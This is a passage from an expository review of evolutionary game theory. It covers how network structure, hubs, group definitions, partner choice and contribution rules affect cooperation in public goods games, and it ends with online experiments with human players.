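r/(k₁ + 1) × [(k₀ − 2)/(k₀ + 1) + 2(n − 1)/(k₁ + 1)] − 1

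The defector shares one more game with the hub, which slightly reduces the first term. But each of the other n − 1 cooperators now supports the hub in two games, instead of one, that the defector cannot exploit. For a hub with 20 neighbours of degree four, this lowers the number of cooperating neighbours it needs at r = 1.8 from 10 to 6. Under cost per game, at r = 3, the number falls from 17 to 10.

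Triangles also help cooperation spread outwards. A cooperating neighbour with a partner receives a share of the hub's contribution to the partner's game, but a defector further out does not. This raises the neighbour's payoff relative to the defector's by r/[(k₀ + 1)(k₁ + 1)], or 0.017 in the example with r = 1.8. The gain is tiny for a large hub, so most of the benefit of triangles must come from the hub's stronger lead over its own neighbours.

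Rong and colleagues then simulated 5,000 players with an average of six neighbours under cost per player, using pairwise comparison with noise of 0.1. They varied the clustering coefficient from 0 to 0.6 while keeping the degree distribution and the tendency of hubs to link to hubs unchanged. Cooperators survived at lower values of r on the more clustered networks.

In a second set of simulations, at r = 1.8, only the largest hub and nine of its poorly connected neighbours cooperated at the start. Cooperation spread faster where clustering was high, and more of the poorly connected players took it up. On less clustered networks, it could not spread further until enough other hubs had switched to cooperating.

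This test began with a cooperating hub that already had supporters, so it shows how triangles help cooperation spread, but not how a hub first comes to cooperate. Triangles may also make cooperation more fragile under harsher conditions. Rong and colleagues cite earlier work on two-player games in which cooperators were common on highly clustered scale-free networks when the temptation to defect was moderate, but easily disappeared once the temptation passed a threshold.

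## Groups that differ from neighbourhoods

Many triangles in social networks come from groups. When three people write a paper together, for example, that one project links each of them to the other two. Neighbourhood games instead derive groups from links, so they can include groups that never meet. Someone with 100 acquaintances rarely works with all of them at once, but in the standard model that person hosts a 101-player game and joins 100 others.

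A triangle of links can represent one three-person project or three two-person projects. In *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks*, Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2020) therefore argue that there is no unique way to define a group in an ordinary network.

### Players and groups as two layers

A bipartite network has two kinds of points, players and groups, and each link joins a player to a group they belong to. The number of groups per player and the number of players per group can then vary separately, whereas in neighbourhood games degree determines both.

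If player i belongs to qᵢ groups, the payoff formula stays the same, except that the sum runs over those groups and a cooperator contributes qᵢcᵢ in total. If all groups have the same size G, every player breaks even at r = G, however many groups it belongs to. Exposure is still unequal under cost per game, where a cooperator's net sacrifice is qᵢc(1 − r/G), so a cooperator in ten groups sacrifices ten times as much as a cooperator in one.

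Suppose a researcher, Ida, has three projects, each with two different colleagues. Colleagues on the same project know each other, but those on different projects do not. Ida is then the hub of a seven-person network and has six neighbours. With r = 2 and c = 1, the two descriptions give:

| | Neighbourhood games | Real projects |
|---|---|---|
| Ida's games | One of 7 players, six of 3 | Three of 3 players |
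| Each colleague's games | One of 7 players, two of 3 | One of 3 players |
| Ida breaks even at r | 3.27 | 3 |
| Ida's payoff as the only cooperator, cost per game | −2.71 | −1.00 |
| Ida's payoff if everyone cooperates, cost per game | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| Ida's payoff if everyone cooperates, cost per player | 2.85 | 3.67 |
| Each colleague's payoff if everyone cooperates, cost per player | 0.69 | 0.56 |

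The neighbourhood version counts each project twice, because both colleagues host a game for the same three people. It also adds a seven-player game that nobody actually plays. These extra games exaggerate Ida's possible gains and losses under cost per game, and understate her advantage under cost per player. Under cost per player with the real projects, each colleague puts a full unit into their only project, while Ida puts a third of a unit into each of hers.

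The same nine links could also represent nine two-person projects. Ida would then play six games and break even at r = 2.

### The groups behind a collaboration network

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues compared neighbourhoods with real groups using data on 13,861 authors and 19,465 preprints in condensed-matter physics. On average, a preprint had 2.76 authors, and an author had 3.87 preprints and 6.44 co-authors. Neighbourhood games on the co-author network therefore have 7.44 players on average, nearly three times as many as the teams that wrote the preprints. A few authors had very many co-authors, but very large teams were rare.

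The simulations began with half the players cooperating and ran for 100,000 rounds before the researchers measured cooperation. They tested three copying rules: pairwise comparison, copying the neighbour with the highest payoff, and copying a neighbour chosen with probability proportional to its payoff. Under all three, and both cost rules, cooperation began at a lower r with the real groups. The researchers concluded that real group structure promotes cooperation.

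Peña and Rochat offer the simpler explanation that the real groups are smaller. At r = 3, a contributor to a group of average size gets back 109% of its contribution in the real groups but only 40% in the neighbourhood games. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues acknowledged that group size played a part. Their comparison shows that neighbourhood games can greatly overstate the r needed for cooperation, but it does not isolate any benefit from how the real groups overlap. To isolate such a benefit, Peña and Rochat recommend comparing the real groups with randomised versions.

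Under cost per player, cooperation could spread even when r was below 1, meaning that the pot paid out less than players put in. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues explain that hubs contribute so little to each project that they are practically free-riders, yet their high incomes lead others to copy their cooperation.

This can happen in Ida's projects. At r = 0.9, if everyone cooperates, Ida earns 1.10 and each colleague loses 0.30. A colleague who defects raises their own payoff to 0.40, but Ida still earns 0.80, so the colleague may copy her and start contributing again. Full cooperation leaves the seven players 0.70 worse off in total than if nobody contributed. A high level of cooperation in such a model therefore does not guarantee that the population benefits.

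The same researchers simulated artificial collaboration networks of 5,000 players in groups of three, five or seven. With pairwise comparison and cost per game, cooperation dominated only when r exceeded the group size. With cost per player, it began to dominate at about a fifth of the group size, or r = 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. Splitting the cost had a large effect even though all groups in a network were the same size.

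### Equal groups, unequal numbers of groups

The collaboration data differed from the neighbourhood games in several ways at once. *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* (Gómez-Gardeñes, Vilone and Sánchez, 2011) isolated one of these differences by fixing group size at three, four or five and varying only how unevenly players were spread over groups.

Each network grew to 5,000 players as newcomers joined, each forming a new group. In the more even networks, newcomers chose partners at random, so most players belonged to a similar number of groups. In the uneven networks, newcomers preferred players who already belonged to many groups, which produced hubs. The average number of groups per player was the same in both. Half the players cooperated at the start, payoffs accumulated, and each setting had 100 runs.

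| How players copy | Cost per game | Cost per player |
|---|---|---|
| A random partner, if better paid, with odds that rise with the payoff difference | Cooperation begins near r/G = 0.5 on both, then rises faster on the even networks | Begins near 0.2 on the uneven networks and 0.5 on the even ones |
| A partner chosen with odds proportional to payoff | No difference | Begins somewhat earlier on the uneven networks |
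| The best-paid partner, if better paid | Begins near 0.5 on both, but the even networks reach full cooperation sooner | Begins at very low r on the uneven networks, but the even ones reach full cooperation much sooner |

Under cost per game, hubs did not help cooperation with any of the three copying rules. Under cost per player, hubs let cooperation begin at a lower r, but in groups of four or five the even networks often had more cooperation at higher r. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues conclude that the advantage reported in 2008 arose because neighbourhood games combine unequal numbers of games with unequal group sizes.

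This fits the long simulations by Manfredi and colleagues, where the scale-free network had almost no advantage under cost per game at r = 3, despite its many small games.

### Who can copy whom

Peña and Rochat assigned players to groups at random and independently varied the number of groups per player and the size of the groups, making each either equal or scale-free. Unequal numbers of groups per player raised cooperation. Unequal group sizes alone raised cooperation up to a certain r and reduced it above that, as cooperators gathered in small groups and defectors in large ones. Combining both kinds of inequality produced only slightly more cooperation than unequal numbers of groups alone.

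Peña and Rochat suggest that differences in the networks being compared could explain why their result seems to contradict the 2011 one. They compared hubs with a population in which everyone belonged to exactly the same number of groups, while the even networks in the 2011 study still had moderate variation. Some variation may help cooperation and further inequality may add little, but neither study tested a full range between the extremes.

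The studies also differ in how their simulations ended. In the 2011 study, cooperators and defectors sometimes coexisted on the uneven networks but never on the even ones. Peña and Rochat found mostly coexistence when players belonged to equal numbers of groups, and mostly takeovers by one strategy when the numbers were unequal. In their simulations with hubs, the strategy used by most hubs usually spread to all players.

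Peña and Rochat explain the 2008 result mainly by who can copy whom. In standard neighbourhood games, players meet their neighbours' neighbours but can copy only their direct neighbours. When Peña and Rochat kept the same games but let players copy anyone they played with, cooperation rose slightly on a ring. On scale-free networks, it fell so much that hubs no longer gave cooperation an advantage. Cooperation partly recovered when players were more likely to copy those with whom they shared many games, especially small ones.

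In a star, the hub's neighbours all play in the hub's game, and each also plays a two-player game with the hub. Under cost per player, a cooperating neighbour contributes 1 in total and gets an extra r/4 back from its two-player game, while everyone receives the same share of the hub's pot. Defecting neighbours therefore earn more than cooperating ones whenever r is below 4, however many neighbours the hub has. The threshold is also 4 under cost per game. This difference in payoffs does not matter if the neighbours can copy only the hub, but if they can copy each other, defection can spread directly among them.

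Peña and Rochat also simulated two stars with linked hubs, where only one hub defected at the start. Under the standard rule, the feedback described earlier generally led the defecting hub and its neighbours to cooperate. When players could copy anyone they played with, defection typically spread to the whole population.

Members of a real group can often see how the others behave and what they gain. The 2011 simulations with fixed-size groups let each member copy any other member of the group. This may be another reason why hubs helped less there, since the hub mechanism works best when many people watch the hub but not each other.

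### Thresholds on hypergraphs

Recent work mostly describes groups with hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can each join more than two players. A hypergraph represents each group as one link and contains the same information as a bipartite network.

When groups form at random and all have the same size, the result can be close to that in a well-mixed population. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated 1,000 players in random groups of two to five. Players averaged their payoffs and compared themselves with the member of one of their groups who had the highest payoff. Cooperation could begin below r = G when there were few groups, but the threshold approached G as players joined more of them.

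In *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026) derive a threshold for large populations in which every player belongs to q groups of size G. They assume weak selection and death-birth updating. Their hyperedge approximation extends the pair approximation from linked pairs to whole groups by tracking how often each mixture of cooperators and defectors occurs within a group.

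The central result is that a cooperator has, on average, one more cooperating partner than a defector across its other q − 1 groups. In the linear public goods game, an extra cooperating partner is worth rc/G. Cooperating in all q groups has a net cost of qc(1 − r/G). Selection favours cooperation when the first amount exceeds the second, which gives

r* = Gq/(q + 1)

Sheng and colleagues state this threshold for groups of two and three. The same reasoning extends it to larger groups, because their rule for games that break down into pairwise exchanges holds for any group size.

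| Groups per player | r* in groups of 3 | r* in groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 4.55 |
| Very many | 3.00 | 5.00 |

Cooperation evolves most easily when players belong to few groups, because the benefit of one extra cooperating partner stays the same while a cooperator gives up more with every group it joins. Sheng and colleagues checked the approximation against two million simulations per setting on a population of 95, and it closely matched the results. They report that it stays accurate when players belong to different numbers of groups. But the formula has only one value of q, so it cannot show what hubs contribute.

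The approximation also covers games where each further contribution is worth more or less than the one before. These games cannot be split into pairwise interactions, and exact methods become impractical for them when groups have four or more members.

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) give approximate formulas for uneven hypergraphs in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, also under weak selection but with averaged payoffs. Their death-birth formula reduces to the same Gq/(q + 1) when every player belongs to the same number of groups, the population is large and any two groups share at most one member.

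In their formulas, the threshold also depends on the copying rule. Under pairwise comparison, a population in which every player belongs to the same number of groups has the same threshold as a mixed population, G(N − 1)/(N − G). For 1,000 players, each in four groups of five, the threshold is 5.02 under pairwise comparison and 4.02 under death-birth updating.

Players can also choose a successful group and then copy a random member. This lowers the threshold further, to Gq/(G + q − 1) in a large population whose groups share at most one member. For four groups of five, the threshold is 2.5. Cooperators raise the earnings of their whole group, so successful groups tend to contain more of them. Choosing a member at random also avoids favouring defectors. More overlap between groups lowers the threshold again.

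### Hubs in explicitly defined groups

For averaged payoffs and weak selection, hubs make cooperation slightly harder. Let η be the average of the squared numbers of groups per player, divided by the square of the average number. It equals 1 when all players belong to the same number of groups and rises with inequality. If all groups have the same size, the pairwise-comparison formula in Wang and colleagues becomes

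r* = G(N/η − 1)/(N/η − G)

This is the threshold for a mixed population of N/η players. With 1,000 players in groups of five and η = 10 (very high inequality), the threshold rises from 5.02 to 5.21. Under death-birth updating with an average of four groups per player, it rises from 4.02 to 4.26. Averaging payoffs removes the hub's income advantage, and weak selection allows little of the feedback that can make a cooperating hub successful.

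Hubs can still help cooperators when payoffs are accumulated and selection is stronger. *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions* reports simulations with 500 players on scale-free networks with many triangles. Every link started as a two-player game, and the researchers then replaced triangles with three-player games. As the share replaced rose from none to all, the synergy factor at which cooperators survived fell from 78% to 60% of the mixed-population threshold. On random networks without large hubs, it stayed just below 100%.

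The mixed-population threshold itself rises from 2 towards 3 as pairs become groups of three, so the required r may not have fallen. The change in percentages nevertheless fits a calculation for a cooperating hub. If a share p of all other players cooperates, and each neighbour belongs to ξ times as many groups as the hub, the hub earns as much as its average defecting neighbour at approximately

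r/G = 1/[1 + (G − 1)p(1 − ξ)]

With p = 0.5 and ξ = 0.1, a hub needs a return per contribution of 0.69 in pairs and 0.53 in groups of three, which correspond to r = 1.38 and r = 1.58. Larger groups lower the required return per contribution but raise the required r. The hub's advantage disappears at ξ = 1.

The position of the first cooperators also matters. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,400 players who each took part in an average of six two-player games and two three-player games. In pairs, the second contribution added half as much as the first. In groups of three, each further contribution added 1.5 times as much as the one before. Payoffs accumulated across games, cooperators paid the full cost in every game, and players updated their strategies by pairwise comparison.

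When everyone played the same number of games, the outcome was close to that of a mixed population. Scale-free hypergraphs supported cooperation at a lower r. When 5% of players cooperated at the start, full cooperation required a lower r than in a mixed population if they were the best-connected players, and a higher r if they were the least connected. Hubs helped most when the same players had many games of both sizes. Llabrés and colleagues thus found an advantage for hubs under cost per game that did not appear in the 2011 simulations with fixed group sizes, but the later study's nonlinear returns and mixed group sizes prevent a direct comparison.

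A hub's initial strategy therefore remains important with explicit groups, at least when payoffs accumulate. Cooperation can also still begin at a low r on uneven networks when cooperators split their cost. However, hubs no longer have a general advantage when cooperators pay a cost per game.

When players belong to unequal numbers of groups, the best way to distribute resources can also change. *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks* (2025) finds that giving all players equal resources best supports cooperation in a single linear game and on hypergraphs where all players have similar positions. On uneven hypergraphs, equal resources may not be best, and the paper recommends extra support for people with few connections. This would counter the effect of cost-splitting, which tends to enrich hubs at the expense of the people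 around them.

Most of these models require a player to use one strategy in all its groups. Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, let players cooperate in pairs but defect in groups of three, or the reverse. Their games are prisoner's dilemmas with no shared pot, and players can copy a partner's strategy from either kind of game. Separate strategies could produce more cooperation than a single one, and the outcome depended strongly on how many pairs also played together in a group of three.

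## Players who choose their partners and their contributions

In most of the models so far, a hub that loses money to defectors keeps the same neighbours and goes on paying into the same pots. People can often change partners or put more of their money into the projects that pay best, and either response changes how much they stand to gain or lose.

### One new link

In the earlier example of a new link, at r = 3 under cost per game, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours gained 2 if its new contact and the contact's four neighbours all cooperated, and lost 1 if they all defected. Suppose instead that the contact defects but its four neighbours cooperate. Five of the six players in the contact's game then contribute, so the cooperator receives 2.5 after contributing 1, a gain of 1.5. It loses 0.5 in its own game, so the link raises its total payoff by 1 even though its new neighbour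 contributes nothing.

The full range of outcomes for the cooperator is:

| Cooperators among the contact's neighbours | Contact defects | Contact cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +1.0 | +2.0 |

The contact's own strategy matters as much as the strategies of two of its neighbours. A player who refused all defectors would turn down some links worth +1 and accept some worth nothing.

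The defector gains 2.6 from the link and each of its four existing neighbours gains 0.1, while the cooperator's four existing neighbours lose 0.5 each because they now share their pot with a free-rider. Both linked players gain, so neither has a reason to refuse the link. But the defector gains 1.6 more than the cooperator, so where players imitate those who do better, a link that benefits a cooperator can still help defection spread.

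### Players who know only their own earnings

To choose links with the help of this table, a player would need to know the strategies of people two links away. The model of Pichler and Shapiro goes to the other extreme. Players know nothing about anyone else, not even how much their neighbours earn, so they cannot imitate. Each player compares its total payoff with what it has come to expect:

aspiration = lowest remembered payoff + α × (highest remembered payoff − lowest remembered payoff)

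satisfaction = current payoff − aspiration + a small random error

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the player's greediness. A player whose payoffs have ranged from 0 to 20 aspires to a payoff of 13 if α = 0.65 and 6 if α = 0.3.

A satisfied player changes nothing. A player whose satisfaction is −s may switch strategy, add a link to a random player or cut a link to a random neighbour. Each change happens independently with probability tanh(s/8), so the player may make all three at once or none. This probability is 24% when s is 2 and 76% when s is 8.

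Players also get used to what they have, which Pichler and Shapiro call habituation. The highest and lowest payoffs a player remembers both move 1% closer to the current payoff at every step, unless the current payoff is a new record, which replaces the old one immediately. Suppose the player with α = 0.65 now earns a steady 15. Its satisfaction starts at 2, halves about every 70 steps and reaches 0.1, the typical size of the random error, after about 300. From then on, random errors often make the player dissatisfied with an unchanged income.

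Pichler and Shapiro simulated 1,000 players who all began as defectors with no links, so only random errors could produce the first cooperators. At r = 4 and greediness α = 0.65, players quickly accumulated links while cooperation rose briefly and fell back. Cooperation then stayed low for a long period, with growing fluctuations. At around step 15,000, it jumped to a high level and the number of links rose further. Repeated runs went through the same stages at different times. At r = 3 with the same greediness, cooperation remained low, and at r = 10 or more it was high regardless of greediness.

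The high level of cooperation is an average over 100 steps. From one step to the next, cooperation sometimes fell almost to zero and then recovered. Habituation causes these crashes. Many players stop being satisfied at about the same time and switch to defection, everyone's income collapses, and the resulting dissatisfaction drives them back to cooperation. Crashes are more frequent when players are greedier or have shorter memories.

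Cooperators hardly clustered. For most parameter values, the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours differed from the share in the whole population by less than one percentage point. Clustering, which protects cooperators on lattices, therefore does very little to protect them here.

A simple case suggests what replaces it. Let every player have 20 neighbours at r = 4, and let everyone remember a highest payoff of 63, which is what full cooperation pays, and a lowest payoff of 0. With α = 0.65, they all aspire to 41:

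| Share of other players who cooperate | Cooperator earns | Chance that it switches | Defector earns | Chance that it switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 57 | 0% | 74 | 0% |
| 50% | 23 | 98% | 40 | 12% |
| 7% | −11 | Nearly 100% | 6 | Nearly 100% |

From 50%, cooperation falls to about 7% in the next step because nearly all cooperators start defecting. Almost everyone is then dissatisfied and switches, which raises cooperation to 93%. At that level everyone is content until they habituate. Defectors earn more than cooperators at every stage, but no player sees this or copies them.

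This may also explain why greediness helped cooperation, especially at low r. In the example, defectors with α = 0.65 stay dissatisfied until 51% of the others cooperate, while those with α = 0.3 are satisfied at 24%.

The rebound in this example depends on everyone switching together. All players in the simulations update at the same time, and Pichler and Shapiro suggest that letting them update one by one might weaken the synchronisation. Until someone tests this, it is unclear how much of the cooperation comes from the players' rules and how much from the timing.

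### The lattice version

The decision rules come from *Emergence of social cohesion in a model society of greedy, mobile individuals* (Roca and Helbing, 2011). Players occupy a square lattice with some empty sites. A player's neighbours are those on the eight surrounding sites, and a dissatisfied player may move to an empty site instead of changing individual links. Moderate greediness favoured both cooperation and the formation of dense groups. Rising greediness increased individual returns at first, but eventually destroyed both cooperation and the dense groups.

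Xia, Meloni and Moreno (2012), in *Effects of Environment Knowledge on Agglomeration and Cooperation*, reproduced the model with 5,000 players on 10,000 sites. At r = 5 and α = 0.3, a population of defectors became about 70% cooperative, and few players were still moving by the end. Players updated one at a time, so cooperation on the lattice does not require simultaneous switching and depends more on players' positions, since cooperators gather in clusters.

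Xia and colleagues also identify a second dilemma in the model: a dense neighbourhood gives its members more games and potentially more income, but free-riding also earns the most there. This is close to Pichler and Shapiro's secondary dilemma, except that the lattice limits its severity. A player on the lattice can join at most nine games, each with at most nine players, whereas on Pichler and Shapiro's network the only limit is the size of the population. Pichler and Shapiro attribute the severity of their crashes to this difference, since a loss of satisfaction on the lattice affects only a few neighbours.

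Xia and colleagues then gave players some information about others. Little changed when players based their aspirations partly on their neighbours' past payoffs. When players were satisfied only if they also did well compared with their neighbours' current average, they competed with their neighbours, cooperation fell sharply and dense groups broke up. Cooperation rose when players who had just moved could copy the most successful player in their new neighbourhood.

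In an interview for *Cooperation vs. Competition* (Dambrot, 2011), Roca argued that cooperation is hard to explain if people mainly optimise or imitate, but much easier to explain if they seek an income that satisfies them. He added that this argument needed evidence about how people actually decide.

### Equal exposure at a higher level

Pichler and Shapiro say their rules overcome both the temptation to defect and the secondary dilemma. In one sense the rules do, because players end up with many links and mostly cooperate, and so collect the shared gains that cautious players would miss.

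But when cooperation was high, most players had a similar number of links and there were no hubs, even when the simulation began with a scale-free network. The rules make this likely. A player who wants a new link picks any other player with equal probability, so hubs attract no more new partners than others do, while every dissatisfied neighbour of a hub may cut its link to it. Hubs therefore tend to lose links faster than they gain them.

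The model is thus of little help in judging whether cooperation can survive when some players remain far more exposed than others. Overall exposure does not fall either. At r = 4, a lone cooperator with four neighbours who each have four links loses 1 per round. If everyone has 20 links, a lone cooperator loses 17. Players end up sharing a large risk equally, and in the crashes it affects all of them at once.

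The players do not solve the secondary dilemma by choosing links carefully, either. They add and cut links with equal probability, yet the total number of links grows. Pichler and Shapiro infer that adding a link tends to increase satisfaction more than removing one, so players stop making changes sooner after adding a link. Links to defectors with enough cooperating neighbours contribute to this growth.

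### When success brings more games

Partner choice can also depend on who has been successful. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) notes that rewiring and partner selection often promote cooperation where defection would otherwise dominate. The effect on cooperation depends heavily on which players get the new links.

*Co-Evolution of Complex Network Public Goods Game under the Edges Rules* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) started with 1,000 players who had four neighbours each. Players tended to cut a link if its combined value to the two players it joined was repeatedly negative. Isolated players could rejoin only if they cooperated, and cooperators with positive payoffs could link to other cooperators. About 68% of players cooperated at r = 2, with an average degree near 3.5. Because these rules reserve new links for cooperators, which requires the population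 to know who they are, the result shows the value of excluding defectors more than the value of rewiring itself. Giving successful cooperators extra links weakened the benefit of readmitting isolated players.

*Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets successful players join more groups without any such filter. Players belong to explicitly defined groups, and cooperators contribute c to each of theirs. A player with total payoff Π may belong to at most aΠ/c groups, though always to at least one. The sensitivity a determines how quickly this limit rises with payoff. Players tend to join groups that pay well and leave those that pay badly. Groups dissolve if they contain only defectors for long enough, and new groups form around players with high payoffs.

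The arithmetic of expansion favours defectors. With c = 1, a cooperator in fully cooperative groups earns r − 1 from each, so it can afford to join more only if a(r − 1) exceeds 1. If a share p of the members of a player's groups contribute, a defector can expand when p exceeds 1/(ar), but a cooperator needs p to exceed (1 + 1/a)/r:

| a | r | Defector expands when contributors exceed | Cooperator expands when contributors exceed |
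|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 83% | 100% (cannot expand) |
| 0.5 | 3 | 67% | 100% (cannot expand) |
| 0.5 | 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 21% | 38% |

Yao and colleagues simulated 1,000 players, starting with 300 groups of three. At a = 0.2, the average player belonged to little more than one group, and cooperation rose with r. At a = 0.5 and r = 3, about 40% cooperated; the population was again sparse, and isolation protected the cooperators. At r = 4, the average player belonged to more than 30 groups. Cooperators formed a dense cluster that left many defectors isolated, but they died out at higher r.

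On a fixed network, a higher r usually helps cooperators. In this model, it also lets defectors expand at lower levels of cooperation, so they reach cooperative groups before those groups are secure. At a = 0.8, cooperation could not last at any r tested. Instead, it went through cycles in which cooperators prospered and joined more groups, defectors followed, incomes fell, and players withdrew into small groups where cooperation could recover. In some cycles, cooperators died out.

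In *Aspiration-induced reconnection in spatial public goods game* (2012), players' aspiration level determined when they changed partners, and an intermediate level also promoted cooperation best. In both models, players' willingness to change connections helps cooperation only up to a point.

### Paying more into smaller pots

A player who cannot change its neighbours may still be able to choose how much to contribute to each game. Splitting a fixed total contribution equally among games reduces a hub's losses, but does not account for the fact that a contribution returns more to its giver in a smaller group.

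In *The public goods game on homogeneous and heterogeneous networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2007), cooperators divide a total contribution of 1 among their games according to the number of players in each. A game with G players receives a share proportional to G^α, where α measures the preference for larger games, not greediness. The shares are equal at α = 0, and negative values favour smaller games.

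In the earlier example of a hub with 20 neighbours of degree four, the preference changes the break-even points as follows:

| Preference | Hub breaks even at r | Hub's neighbour breaks even at r |
|---|---|---|
| Small pots (α = −2) | 5.01 | 5.05 |
| Equal shares (α = 0) | 5.19 | 5.90 |
| Large pots (α = 1) | 5.76 | 8.20 |

The hub's neighbours gain much more than the hub from favouring small pots, because the 21-player game is one of five games for each neighbour but one of 21 for the hub.

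In simulations with 4,000 players on a scale-free network with an average degree of four, cooperation did better the more players favoured small pots. On a square lattice all pots have the same number of players, so the preference makes no difference. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, with equal shares and r = 1.6, about 68% of players cooperated, including nearly all the hubs, which rarely changed strategy.

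When players favour small pots, they put almost nothing into the hub's own game, but the hub's total payoff barely changes. At r = 3 with everyone cooperating, the amount the hub receives from its own game falls from 0.58 to 0.04 as α goes from 0 to −2. Its neighbours move their money to the small games, in which the hub also has a share, and its total payoff rises slightly, from 9.75 to 9.80.

### Following past returns

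The size of a pot says nothing about whether the others pay into it. Meloni, Xia and Moreno (2017), in *Heterogeneous resource allocation can change social hierarchy in public goods games*, let cooperators follow the returns instead. Each game receives a share of the player's money proportional to

exp(α × the player's net earnings from that game in the previous round)

If a cooperator plays two games and earned 1 more in one than in the other, it splits its money equally at α = 0, puts 73% into the better game at α = 1, and puts 98% into it at α = 4.

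The simulations ran each setting at least 500 times on scale-free networks of 10,000 players, who had at least two neighbours each and about four on average. Cooperation began at a lower r as α increased. When α exceeded 2, players mostly put more than 95% of their money into one game and less than 5% into each of the others.

Hubs then lost their lead as hosts. When cooperators split their money equally, games earned roughly similar amounts per member whatever the host's degree. With high α, the most productive games were small, with members who all cooperated and invested nearly everything in that game, while the average earnings of games hosted by hubs fell substantially. These results compare games rather than players' total incomes. A hub can lose income as a host and recover it as a member of other people's games, as the calculation for small pots shows.

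The same distinction affects Meloni and colleagues' conclusion about inequality. With equal splitting, it took almost 70% of the games to produce 80% of total earnings per member. For α above 1, about 24% were enough, and the figure approached 20% as α rose. They compare this with the Pareto principle, under which a fifth of the population has four-fifths of the wealth. But their figures rank games by productivity and don't measure how wealth is distributed among players, many of whom share in both rich and poor games.

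Small games also succeed partly because contributing to them can be profitable for the contributor. Meloni and colleagues examined how players organised themselves at r = 3.5 and r = 4, where anyone who contributes to a three-player game gets back more than they put in. Players who can direct their money can therefore put it into games where contributing is no longer a dilemma. Cooperation also increases at lower r, but this cannot be the reason when r is below 3, since no game on these networks has fewer than three players.

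### Cooperators who act like defectors

When players contribute very different amounts to their games, a cooperator can reduce what the other members receive in some of them. Meloni and colleagues call a link negative if a player contributes so little to a neighbour's game that the other members would receive more without that player, even if their own contributions stayed the same. In their simulations, most links were negative. The positive links formed a sparse backbone that usually connected more than 90% of the players.

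Equal splitting can produce the same effect. Meloni and colleagues describe a wheel, in which a ring of players are all linked to a central hub player. Suppose there are 20 outer players, everyone cooperates and r = 3. Each outer player contributes 1/4 to each of its four games, while the hub contributes 1/21 to each of its 21. In a game hosted by an outer player, each member receives 0.60. If the hub were not in that game, the three outer players would receive 0.75 each from the same contributions of 1/4.

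Without the hub, the outer players would also have one fewer game to contribute to. Each would earn 2 in total, compared with 1.52 in the wheel, where part of the hub's 11.69 comes from their contributions. All 20 would therefore gain by dropping the hub, even though it cooperates, whereas a link to a well-connected defector can be worth having.

Directed payments thus reduce what a cooperator loses in bad games, but the cooperator still draws on the same number of pots. A player who puts 98% of its money into one game still gets a full share of all the others. Hubs can still collect from more pots than other players can, and a defector can still collect from every pot in its neighbourhood.

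Players who want everyone else to keep contributing may need to direct their money differently. *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks* considers repeated games in which players who see a defection in one of their groups never contribute again. In these games, players with many connections are more reliable because they have more income to lose. Players in few groups, who depend on a few other people's contributions, are the most likely to defect.

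One of its examples has six players in three groups of three. Player 1 belongs only to the first group, together with players 2 and 3, who each also belong to a second group. Everyone has the same amount to spend, and r = 2. If players 2 and 3 split their money equally between their two groups, player 1 will keep cooperating only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. If they put 80% into the group they share with player 1, a chance of 31% is enough.

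In 80% of 78,500 random networks of groups, moving contributions slightly towards groups with poorly connected members lowered the chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation. Giving larger endowments to better-connected players lowered it in 63% of the networks, and doing both lowered it in all of them. The combination works because well-connected players have the extra money and poorly connected players receive more of its benefits. It works only if the well-connected players spend the money where it keeps others cooperating, instead of where it earns them the most.

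## Experiments with people on networks

In simulations, players copy better-paid neighbours because researchers program them to. Experiments can show whether people do the same, and whether the shape of a network affects how much they cooperate. Participants play for money, and researchers usually decide who is linked to whom.

### Public goods games on fixed networks

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, ran online games of ten rounds in which 24 people each had five neighbours. In each round, everyone received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. They kept the rest and earned 0.4 points for every point that they and their neighbours contributed, which corresponds to r = 2.4 in a group of six. For each point contributed, the contributor therefore lost a net 0.6 points and each neighbour gained 0.4.

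The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, with all members of a group linked to each other (C = 1), to a random network with few triangles (C = 0.09). Across 23 games, average contributions fell over time in much the same way on all five networks, and they did not differ significantly between networks in any round.

Players earned money only from the pot in their own neighbourhood, whereas in the full set of overlapping games they would also share in their neighbours' pots. If a player split each point equally over six such games, each neighbour would still receive 0.4 points in a separate group of six, but only 0.13 on a large network without triangles, where most of the benefit would go to people two links away. Players on the large network would then have a third as much influence on neighbours they wanted to reward, so the shape of the network might matter more in the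 full game than it did here.

In 30 further games, computer players took four of the 24 positions and always contributed either everything or nothing. People contributed more when the computer players gave everything and less when they gave nothing, a pattern called conditional cooperation. Suri and Watts argue that triangles did not raise contributions overall because they strengthen the influence of low contributions as well as high ones.

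In another 20 games, the researchers tested whether generosity spreads by placing the four full contributors in two linked pairs. People two links away from them gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in games without computer players. This counts against the hub mechanism, which depends on a hub's neighbours passing cooperation on. People linked to two full contributors also gave less than people linked to one, which suggests that some of them took advantage of the full contributors.

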